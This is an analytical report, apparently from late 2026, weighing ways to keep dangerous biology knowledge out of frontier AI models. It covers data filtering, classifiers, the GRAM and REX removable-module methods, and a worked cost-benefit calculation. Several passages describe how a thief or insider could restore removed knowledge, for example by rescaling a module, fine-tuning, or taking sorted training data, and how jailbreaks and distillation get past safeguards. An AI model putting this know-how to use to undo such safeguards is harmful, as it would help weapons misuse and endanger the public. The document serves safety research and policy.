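Wei mentioned that filtering helps if the weights are stolen, but he didn't return to theft when comparing the alternatives. He argued for classifiers as a defense against misuse through Anthropic's service. O'Brien replied that people can reasonably debate filtering for closed models only because those models have other safeguards. Those safeguards would do little to stop a thief who has the weights.

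Anthropic acknowledged this in its account of the ASL-3 protections, and it relies on security to stop thieves from getting the model. Its safeguards report from the same month lists seven ways someone might get help with a weapon. Publicly known jailbreaks come first, as the most likely, and Anthropic aims much of its protection at them. It expects highly effective ones to be available no more than one day in every five to ten. The two kinds of theft come fifth and sixth, and the report gives no comparable estimate for either.

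The decision therefore seems to have been mainly about jailbreaks. That priority is sensible because far more people can type a prompt than can steal a frontier model. But it leaves out the attackers that ASL-3 security isn't designed to stop, including employees with access to the weights and states that specifically target Anthropic.

Classifiers can also fail to protect a model that never leaves the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The 133 million figure shows the size of the gap but is not evidence that anyone misused it. Filtering the training data would have covered that traffic automatically, because it changes the model itself.

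Taking theft more seriously might not have reversed the decision. If narrow filtering has little effect on a model, it has little effect on a stolen copy too, and a thief can use search without being monitored. But it would have changed the comparison, because classifiers offer no protection once a model is stolen. Even weak filtering might then be worth its drawbacks for customers, whereas against jailbreaks it has to do better than classifiers or add enough to them to justify those drawbacks.

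### Anthropic's position by late 2026

Anthropic has not publicly reversed its decision. Its Transparency Hub still mentions only "deduplication and classification" when describing the training data for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, released in September and October 2026. The company treats all three as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it still relies on classifiers to block such help.

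Its research has become more favourable to the general idea of limiting what a model knows. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this as more robust protection against misuse than refusals and classifiers. It also calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because a developer who wants versions with and without advanced virology would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. That objection is narrower than Wei's, and O'Brien's plan to split one model late in training might partly answer it. Anthropic has instead been studying how to confine such knowledge to removable parts of a single model, but it has not used this method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

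## Removable knowledge modules: GRAM and what the thief's copy contains

Several research teams have trained models to store dangerous knowledge in known parts of the network, so that the developer can delete those parts instead of training a second model without the knowledge. The reduced model behaves much like a model trained on filtered data. But the complete version also exists, and a thief may take that one instead.

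### Gradient routing

During training, numbers called gradients determine how each weight is adjusted to reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked some gradients depending on the text, so that chosen text could change only chosen parts of the network. In one experiment, the researchers confined what a model learned about predicting the word "California" to a single number in its internal activity. That number also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California".

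They call this effect absorption. It could make up for labelling errors, because the removable part may still store much of what the model learns from an unlabelled dangerous document. But if a filter misses the document, the whole model learns from it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much gets through. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a small part of the network reserved for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens:

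leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than weapons biology is from ordinary biology, so leakage could be higher for dangerous subjects.

The same researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. Retraining it to match an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for a model trained without the biology articles and 13 million for one treated with RMU. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

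### How GRAM works

The research company AE Studio developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. The method has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each dual-use subject. Each group is a module.
2. When the model reads general text, its general weights learn as usual. Some of the time, the software also switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
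3. When the model reads virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, while the software freezes the general weights for some or all of this text.
4. After training, the developer deletes the module, or leaves it in place for trusted customers.

If *x* is the input to a layer's neurons, their output is

*h* = *E*<sub>general</sub>(*x*) + *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *m*<sub>4</sub>*E*<sub>4</sub>(*x*)

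*E* is the calculation each group of neurons performs, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, configurations from one training run.

In its short account of the method, Anthropic says the general weights are frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text. In the most realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues froze them only about half the time. The general weights therefore learned some of the dual-use material directly, and deleting a module does not remove it.

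### Three tests

Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the text. The score is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's error. A score of 1 means the tested model is as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

The researchers first trained small models, with 26 million weights, on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, and gave four of the topics their own modules. They compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA trains a model on general text alone and then adds a small removable file, called an adapter, for each subject. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

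| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, so a score of 0.77 on removed topics is more impressive than it looks. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, even after fine-tuning on the removed topics. Fine-tuning undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The LoRA scores are low partly because the model was worse at everything.

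How often the software freezes the general weights matters a lot. When Roland and colleagues always froze them on the four special topics, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general ability. When they never froze them, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.97. A developer that wants the reduced model to be safer if stolen would have to accept a somewhat worse product.

The second test used models with 800 million weights. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again removed subjects and resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt did not.

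In the third, the researchers trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, and the larger models regained less of the removed knowledge when fine-tuned. But every attack used the same amount of text, about 0.5 million tokens per subject. For virology, that equaled about 22% of the amount in the smallest model's training data and about 0.2% of the amount in the largest model's. Some of the apparent gain in resistance must come from this shrinking share, and a thief could easily use more text. Roland and colleagues also note that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

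GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With labels on only half the training text, a 400-million-weight model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better). This could be valuable for a frontier developer, whose filter will miss some documents. However, the researchers removed labels at random, while a real classifier probably makes most of its mistakes on certain kinds of document, such as a weapons-related passage in a history book.

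Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model. All three tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone with a practical task.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM has to be used from the start of training, but REX, a method from October 2026, works on existing models. REX moves hazardous knowledge into new experts, then removes those experts. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to the 256 in each layer of Qwen3.5.

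Removing those experts lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 62.9%, and a light round of RMU lowered it further to 32.4%. RMU accounted for more of the drop than the removal did. Putting the experts back without any training raised the score to 80.8%.

REX's score of 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning comes from training the complete model and then removing the experts, which only the developer can do. A thief with the reduced file would have to fine-tune it without the experts. When Jin and colleagues did that, the score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before the RMU step.

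The same thing happened with a second model, Intern-S2, which scored 64.3% before RMU and 64.6% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the unlearning in both models and left only the effect of removing the experts. More of the unlearning survived on Google's Gemma 4. The fine-tuning text contained no life sciences, so a thief who fine-tuned on biology papers would probably recover more knowledge.

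### Which file the thief takes

If a thief breaks into a server that holds only the reduced model, GRAM protects about as well as filtering. The thief could still paste documents into the prompt. In an online discussion of that weakness, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues replied that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users paste in, and that the model might have to read millions of tokens of virology. The developer could not monitor a stolen copy. The stolen copy might still have to read that much text, but this would only take more computing.

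If the thief gets the full checkpoint, GRAM offers no protection. Roland and colleagues multiplied the virology module's output by a number that they gradually raised from 0 to 1. At 1, the model's virology score was about 0.98, and its general ability hadn't changed. The thief would only need to change one setting, which is even easier than undoing RMU.

A thief would also be likely to find the full checkpoint if the developer ran GRAM in the cheapest way. A server that switches modules on for some customers and off for others has to hold all of them, so the virology module would stay in memory even while ordinary users got a model without it.

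An insider with access to both versions would use the full one. GRAM could reduce the number of such insiders. Giving most staff a filtered model would do the same, but it would require a second training run.

Someone might also steal a module by itself. It is presumably useless alone, because it learned to work with one particular set of general weights, but an attacker who already has the reduced model would need only the module to restore the missing knowledge. In the 5-billion-weight model, each module had 351 million weights, about 7% of the total. At the same share, a module of the 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' calculations would take up about 250 gigabytes, and copying it over the faster hidden connection would take eight days, compared with 118 for the whole model.

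That risk is greatest for a developer that publishes the reduced model. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned modular training as a possible way to make them safer. Anyone could then download the general weights legally, and only the module would be left to steal.

### Models for vetted scientists

OpenAI already has a separate model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI says it made the model by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science material, and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The main safeguard is control over who may use it. A thief with a copy would escape that control and have fewer refusals to remove, so the model is probably a better target than GPT-5.5 for anyone who wants help with biology. Filtering the general model's training data would not change this unless OpenAI also kept the most dangerous material out of the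 biologists' version.

OpenAI says it wants to reach the researchers best placed to improve human health while guarding against biological misuse. Many of these researchers may not need the most dangerous material. A developer could restore general virology to their model but still leave out the documents closest to weapons, which would make the theft of that model less serious.

Anthropic does not separate its versions this way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model for vetted organisations as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic described the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same terms, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. The versions therefore seem to differ mostly in their safeguards, and a thief would probably get the same knowledge from either. Because Anthropic has no separate biology model, every server that runs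 the public model may hold all the knowledge available to vetted customers.

A separate model is safer only if the public one really lacks the knowledge and the separate one is harder to steal. It plausibly is harder to steal, because a model with a few hundred customers can run on far fewer machines and the developer can limit its network connections more tightly.

### Old checkpoints and discarded text

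GRAM has the same problem with old checkpoints as unlearning, because every checkpoint from a GRAM training run includes the modules. The complete file would also sit on the training cluster for the whole run.

LoRA may be better in this respect. The main training run uses only general text, so its checkpoints contain no dangerous material except what the filter missed. The developer can train the adapters later on a smaller, isolated set of machines. GRAM worked better when several modules were on at once and when labels were missing, but a developer that cared mostly about theft might reasonably choose LoRA. REX is worse than either because it starts from a finished model with all the knowledge, which the developer must then destroy or lock up.

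A thief could also steal the training text. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all require someone to sort the training data by subject, which produces a collection of just the documents a thief would need. The virology set in the 800-million-weight experiment would take up about 0.16 gigabytes as plain text and could be copied in a little over six hours at 56 kilobits per second. A thief who took this along with the reduced model would avoid the search for good text, which O'Brien and colleagues considered the most likely bottleneck.

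A developer that filters its training data can delete the discarded text before training begins, but with GRAM the training software still needs access to that text. Deleting it afterwards helps, but the company will probably want it again for its next model. The classifier that found the documents needs guarding for the same reason.

### Keeping the parts separate

To make a thief break in twice, a developer would need to keep the modules, old checkpoints and sorted text on systems that share no administrators, passwords or backups with the public service. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into each of two systems. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting into both. If one administrator's account opens both, that chance stays close to 10%. Encrypting the stored modules would also help if the keys were kept elsewhere, but the developer has to decrypt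 a module to run it.

Vetted customers would then need their own servers. At the earlier estimate of $60 an hour to run a model the size of Kimi K3, one extra copy would cost about $526,000 a year, even if it sat idle most of the time. Running all 16 configurations separately would cost about $8.4 million. Roland and colleagues count this as a drawback of other methods, because separate deployments waste hardware when few people use them. But an extra copy would cost far less than training another frontier model, and most developers would probably need only two or three configurations.

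The developer could instead put just the module on a protected machine and have the main server query it. This would be slow, because GRAM puts the module's neurons in every layer. The 5-billion-weight model has 47 layers, so if each exchange between the machines took half a millisecond, the exchanges would add about 24 milliseconds per token. A service that normally produced 50 tokens a second would drop to about 23, unless it could do other work while it waited. This slowdown would affect only the vetted customers.

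Complete separation is harder while the developer is still working on the model. Staff need the full version for safety testing. Roland and colleagues say that how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions is an open question, and the REX results suggest that the modules may have to be attached during that training. A developer that locked the modules away before fine-tuning would have fewer complete copies to guard, but the reduced model on its public servers would probably contain more knowledge of dangerous biology than if the modules had stayed attached during fine-tuning.

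## What the insurance is worth: a worked calculation

A developer should remove dangerous knowledge from a closed model if the harm it expects to prevent outweighs what it gives up. Nobody has good figures for either side, but an example with invented figures still shows which unknowns could change the decision.

### Five numbers multiplied together

For any one way of losing the weights, the expected benefit of removal in a year is

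*B* = *L* × *R* × *H* × *N* × *E*

*L* is the chance that the developer loses control of the weights. *R* is the chance that a copy then reaches someone who wants the removed knowledge, and *H* is the harm the model would add in that person's hands. *N* is the share of such people who can't restore the knowledge. *E* is the share of that group who can't get equally good help elsewhere.

The harm can be split further:

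*H* = *b* × (*u* − 1) × *D*

Here *b* is the chance that the person would carry out an attack successfully without the model, *u* is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance, and *D* is the damage. The example uses a *b* of 1 in 1,000 and a *D* of $1 trillion, which is much less than COVID-19 cost the world. Both are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between tests of AI models and an estimate of real-world risk. Much of that gap comes from not knowing *b* and *D*, whereas experiments can provide some evidence about *u*.

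### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on *u* comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

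Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Little can be concluded from such small numbers, so the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. With a *u* of 1.42, *H* is $420 million.

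The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps as separate exercises, so the trial leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants with AI still got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, which is hard to explain if AI had no effect.

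A later reanalysis makes the result less reassuring. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts and notebooks of people who had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people in the group finished the task, which is 41% of those 29. Clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle because 12 is only 21% of the original 56. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

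Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that, on work done entirely at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A *u* that high in a laboratory would surprise many biologists, who point to the hands-on skill that experiments take. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think their colleagues rely too much on this argument, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. For today's models, the true laboratory *u* is probably between 1.42 and 4.16, though nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with them.

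All of these figures compare having a whole model with having none, but removal takes away only part of a model's help. The clearest benefit in the trial was in keeping human cells alive in a dish, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it. That is an ordinary skill in any biology department, and no sensible filter would remove it. If a filtered model still multiplied success by 1.2, removal would prevent only about half of the $420 million. The example doesn't account for this, so it overstates the value of removal.

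### Three ways to lose a model

The table shows the calculation for three cases: theft by a state that keeps its copy secret, a public leak, and misuse by one insider. Every input except *u* is illustrative.

| | State theft, kept secret | Public leak | One insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, chance per year | 5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| *R*, reaches someone seeking the knowledge | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| *H*, added harm | $420 million | $420 million | $420 million |
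| *N*, cannot restore it | 2% | 50% | 40% |
| *E*, no equal help elsewhere | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| *B*, benefit per year | $4,200 | $283,500 | $16,800 |

A state is the most likely to get the weights, but removing the dangerous knowledge is worth least against states, because few would want that knowledge and those that did could restore it to the model or do without it.

In the leak, somebody among the thousands of people who download the file will probably want the knowledge. A novice could still get it if any capable person restored it and shared the result. If *m* capable people have the weights and each has a chance *c* of doing this, then

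*N* = (1 − *c*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If *c* is 1%, *N* is 50% for 69 capable people and less than 1% for 500. That increase in people would cut the yearly benefit from $283,500 to under $4,000. But *c* may be much lower than 1%. Many hobbyists post models with their refusals removed, but far fewer would want to post one retrained on weapons biology, and hosting sites would have strong reason to delete it.

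For the insider, *L* times *R* is 0.02%. That is what a company would get if 2,000 people could use an unguarded model and one person in ten million sought a weapon in a given year. If 50,000 people had such access, about as many as used the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's blocking classifiers were off, the benefit would rise to $420,000, higher than for the leak. The group can also include people outside the company. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI gave the biosecurity nonprofit an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. Such testing is valuable, but each arrangement adds a few people to the group.

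### What the developer gives up

The filtering itself is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run would cost about $11,500 at the price assumed earlier. The cost depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so filtering a hundred times as much text for a frontier model would cost about $1.15 million, or somewhat more with staff and testing.

Lost usefulness probably costs far more. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, 2% of it from customers who work in biology, and a filtered model loses 5% of that business. The loss is $10 million a year. It could be zero if a narrow filter does no noticeable damage, or several times higher if Jerry Wei is right about how much biology an effective filter has to remove. This estimate also leaves out the harm from research that slows down or doesn't happen, such as a delayed vaccine project, which is as hard to price as a pandemic.

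Together that makes $11.15 million a year for a company that trains one such model annually. The three benefits add up to about $305,000.

### Thieves who don't need the knowledge

Removing dangerous knowledge would hinder novices most, but states are the most likely to steal the weights. This mismatch weakens the whole case for removal, and the example quantifies it.

The best reason to include state theft in the calculation is that the stolen copy could later leak to the public. If a state has a 5% chance of letting its copy escape, the yearly chance of a public leak rises by 0.25 percentage points. Removal is then worth about another $142,000 a year, 34 times what it is worth if the state keeps the copy to itself.

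The delay matters, though, because a state might use its copy for a year before losing it, and by then novices may be able to download something just as good. If that lowered *E* from 30% to 5%, the $142,000 would shrink to about $24,000.

A smaller version of the mismatch exists among the people who download a leak. Suppose that nine of ten people seeking a weapon are novices who can't restore the knowledge, and the tenth is a trained microbiologist who can. If the model adds 20 times as much danger in the microbiologist's hands as in each novice's, the novices are 90% of the people but account for only 9/29, or 31%, of the added harm. *N* should be the share of added harm, not the share of people. The model might add much more danger in an expert's hands partly because, as Hong and colleagues suggest, experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next, while novices often can't.

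Better filtering could narrow this gap only if it also hindered trained people, and there is little evidence that it would. Even for specialised protein models, UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering removed the targeted abilities with little other damage, but that the effect might not withstand fine-tuning. Those models are smaller than a leading chatbot and easier to retrain.

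### An open model that is almost as good

*E* depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones, and the answer varies with who is measuring and what.

| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
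| Assembling furniture from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), for which he looked up when a public closed model first matched each open model's score. The research organisation Epoch AI produced the four-month average and lists the furniture result on its page *Open-weight models*. The hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Public tests may make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

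By Raschka's figures, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on general ability, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. A thief who took Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had about nine weeks before anyone could download a model of equal general ability. The laboratory trial lasted about as long, and only nine of its 153 participants completed the core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials supplied. Someone who stole the model before its release would have had a longer lead, and Raschka notes that AI laboratories may reach a given score privately well before the public sees it.

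A further obstacle for novices is that a stolen frontier model needs many expensive processors to run. They may do better to wait for a comparable model that runs on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models this small matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

None of these measures is about weapons biology, where the gap could be quite different. Recent closed models may not have pulled far ahead. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology but saw mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump, so an open model several months behind might be nearly as useful to an attacker. (It is also possible that the tests no longer distinguish between very good models.)

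bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports a small comparison in which a molecular biologist asked several models to research a method for preparing clinical samples and graded the results. Kimi K3 and an open DeepSeek model scored 85%, Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused. This suggests that a person with an ordinary biology question has no need to steal a closed model's weights, though a single question can't rank the models, and Kimi K3 dropped to 75% on a lower effort setting.

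If developers of open models also filtered out dangerous biology, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, *E* in the leak could approach 100%, and the benefit would more than triple, to $945,000. Removal from closed models and removal from open ones therefore make each other more valuable. A company that filters its closed model while equally capable open models keep the knowledge gets a few months of protection.

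A few months may still be useful. UK AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before others have the same abilities without safeguards. In biology, governments and companies could use the time to improve how they screen DNA orders, for example. A leak would end that period early, but removing the dangerous knowledge beforehand would preserve some of it.

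### Copying a model by asking it questions

Instead of breaking in, a company that wants a rival's abilities can train its own model on the rival model's answers to millions of requests, which is called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese developers of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the developers took billions of tokens, often through resellers who hid where the requests came from, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

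This probably reduces the commercial motive for theft. The companies that would gain most from stolen weights are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If these companies can get most of what they want by copying, at little risk, they have less reason to break into a data centre.

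Distillation doesn't copy everything a model can do. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the leading American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. The news site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. A copy learns from the answers a model gives, and a closed model's safeguards block many of the most dangerous answers. The skills the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot include software engineering, mathematics and legal writing, but not biology. So copying can satisfy a thief who wants a good product, but a thief who wants help with a weapon has about as much reason as before to steal the weights.

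If copying halved the chance of state theft, from 5% to 2.5% a year, the total benefit of removal, including leaks after theft, would fall by only about a sixth. The benefit could also rise. The agencies advise American companies to detect copying campaigns and subtly alter the answers they return, and if this worked, stealing the weights would become more tempting.

### Which guesses decide the answer

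With leaks after theft included, removal in the example is worth about $446,000 a year, or about 4% of its assumed cost. That ratio means little by itself, so the next table starts with the public leak case, where removal is worth $283,500, and changes one number at a time.

| Quantity | In the example | Range tried | Benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model (*b*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | $3,000 to $2.8 million |
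| Damage (*D*) | $1 trillion | $100 billion to $10 trillion | $28,000 to $2.8 million |
| Factor added by the model (*u*) | 1.42 | 1 to 4.16 | $0 to $2.1 million |
| Chance of a leak (*L*) | 0.5% | 0.05% to 5% | $28,000 to $2.8 million |
| No equal help elsewhere (*E*) | 30% | 5% to 100% | $47,000 to $945,000 |
| Cannot restore the knowledge (*N*) | 50% | 1% to 90% | $6,000 to $510,000 |
| Reaches someone seeking it (*R*) | 90% | 50% to 100% | $158,000 to $315,000 |

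The harm and the chance of a leak matter most but have the least evidence behind them. Research on filtering mostly concerns *N*. A weak method can make the insurance almost worthless, but once half of the relevant people can't restore the knowledge, even perfect resistance would only double the insurance's value. At this point, a better estimate of *u* would probably help a developer more than another improvement in tamper resistance. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models is an obvious way to get that estimate.

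No single change in the table makes the leak worth $11.15 million a year, but two together come close. If models now multiply success by 4.16 and no open model offers equal help after a leak, the total is about $10.8 million. If the filter lost no sales, its price would be $1.15 million, and a *u* of 2.62, the top of the trial's range, would be enough to justify it. But a filter narrow enough to lose no sales might also be easier to undo, which would lower *N*.

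A company that reasonably believes a pandemic could cost $10 trillion or more would find removal worthwhile on much weaker assumptions. But it should also use that figure to value every other way of preventing a pandemic, some of which may do more for the same money.

### Removal or better security

The most direct competitor for the money is security. A security measure that cuts the chance of losing the weights by a fraction *s* prevents

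*L* × *R* × *H* × *E* × *s*

and removal prevents the same product with *N* in place of *s*. *E* appears in both, because keeping the weights in doesn't help either if the attacker can use an open model instead. So for the same price, removal is the better purchase only when *N* is larger than *s*. In the example, a security measure would have to halve the chance of a public leak to match it. Against a state that keeps its copy secret, a measure that cut the chance of theft by 3% would already do more.

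The two are partly substitutes. If each alone would halve the harm, together they leave a quarter of it, so whichever the company adds second prevents only half as much harm as it would alone.

Better security also reduces risks outside biology, such as hackers misusing the model or rivals selling it. Suppose a leak would cost the company $5 billion in lost business. Cutting the yearly chance of a leak from 0.5% to 0.4% would then save the company an expected $5 million a year, compared with about $113,000 of expected biological harm prevented. A company therefore has strong commercial reasons to pay for security, but few to pay for removal, which reduces its sales and mostly protects other people. If governments want developers to remove knowledge from closed models, they may have to require it or pay for it.

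No developer seems to have published how burdensome either measure is in practice. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND expects the lowest security levels to impose little burden, while the top two can involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on where researchers travel. Weights are easier to protect than ideas because a company can keep them in one place, so protecting weights alone should be less burdensome. A developer would do well to take the easy security steps first, and then compare removal with the more burdensome ones.

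One easy way to reduce the risk from insiders is to let fewer people use models without safeguards. Cutting that number from 2,000 to 200 could reduce the risk by about 90%, whereas removing dangerous knowledge reduces it by 40% in the example.
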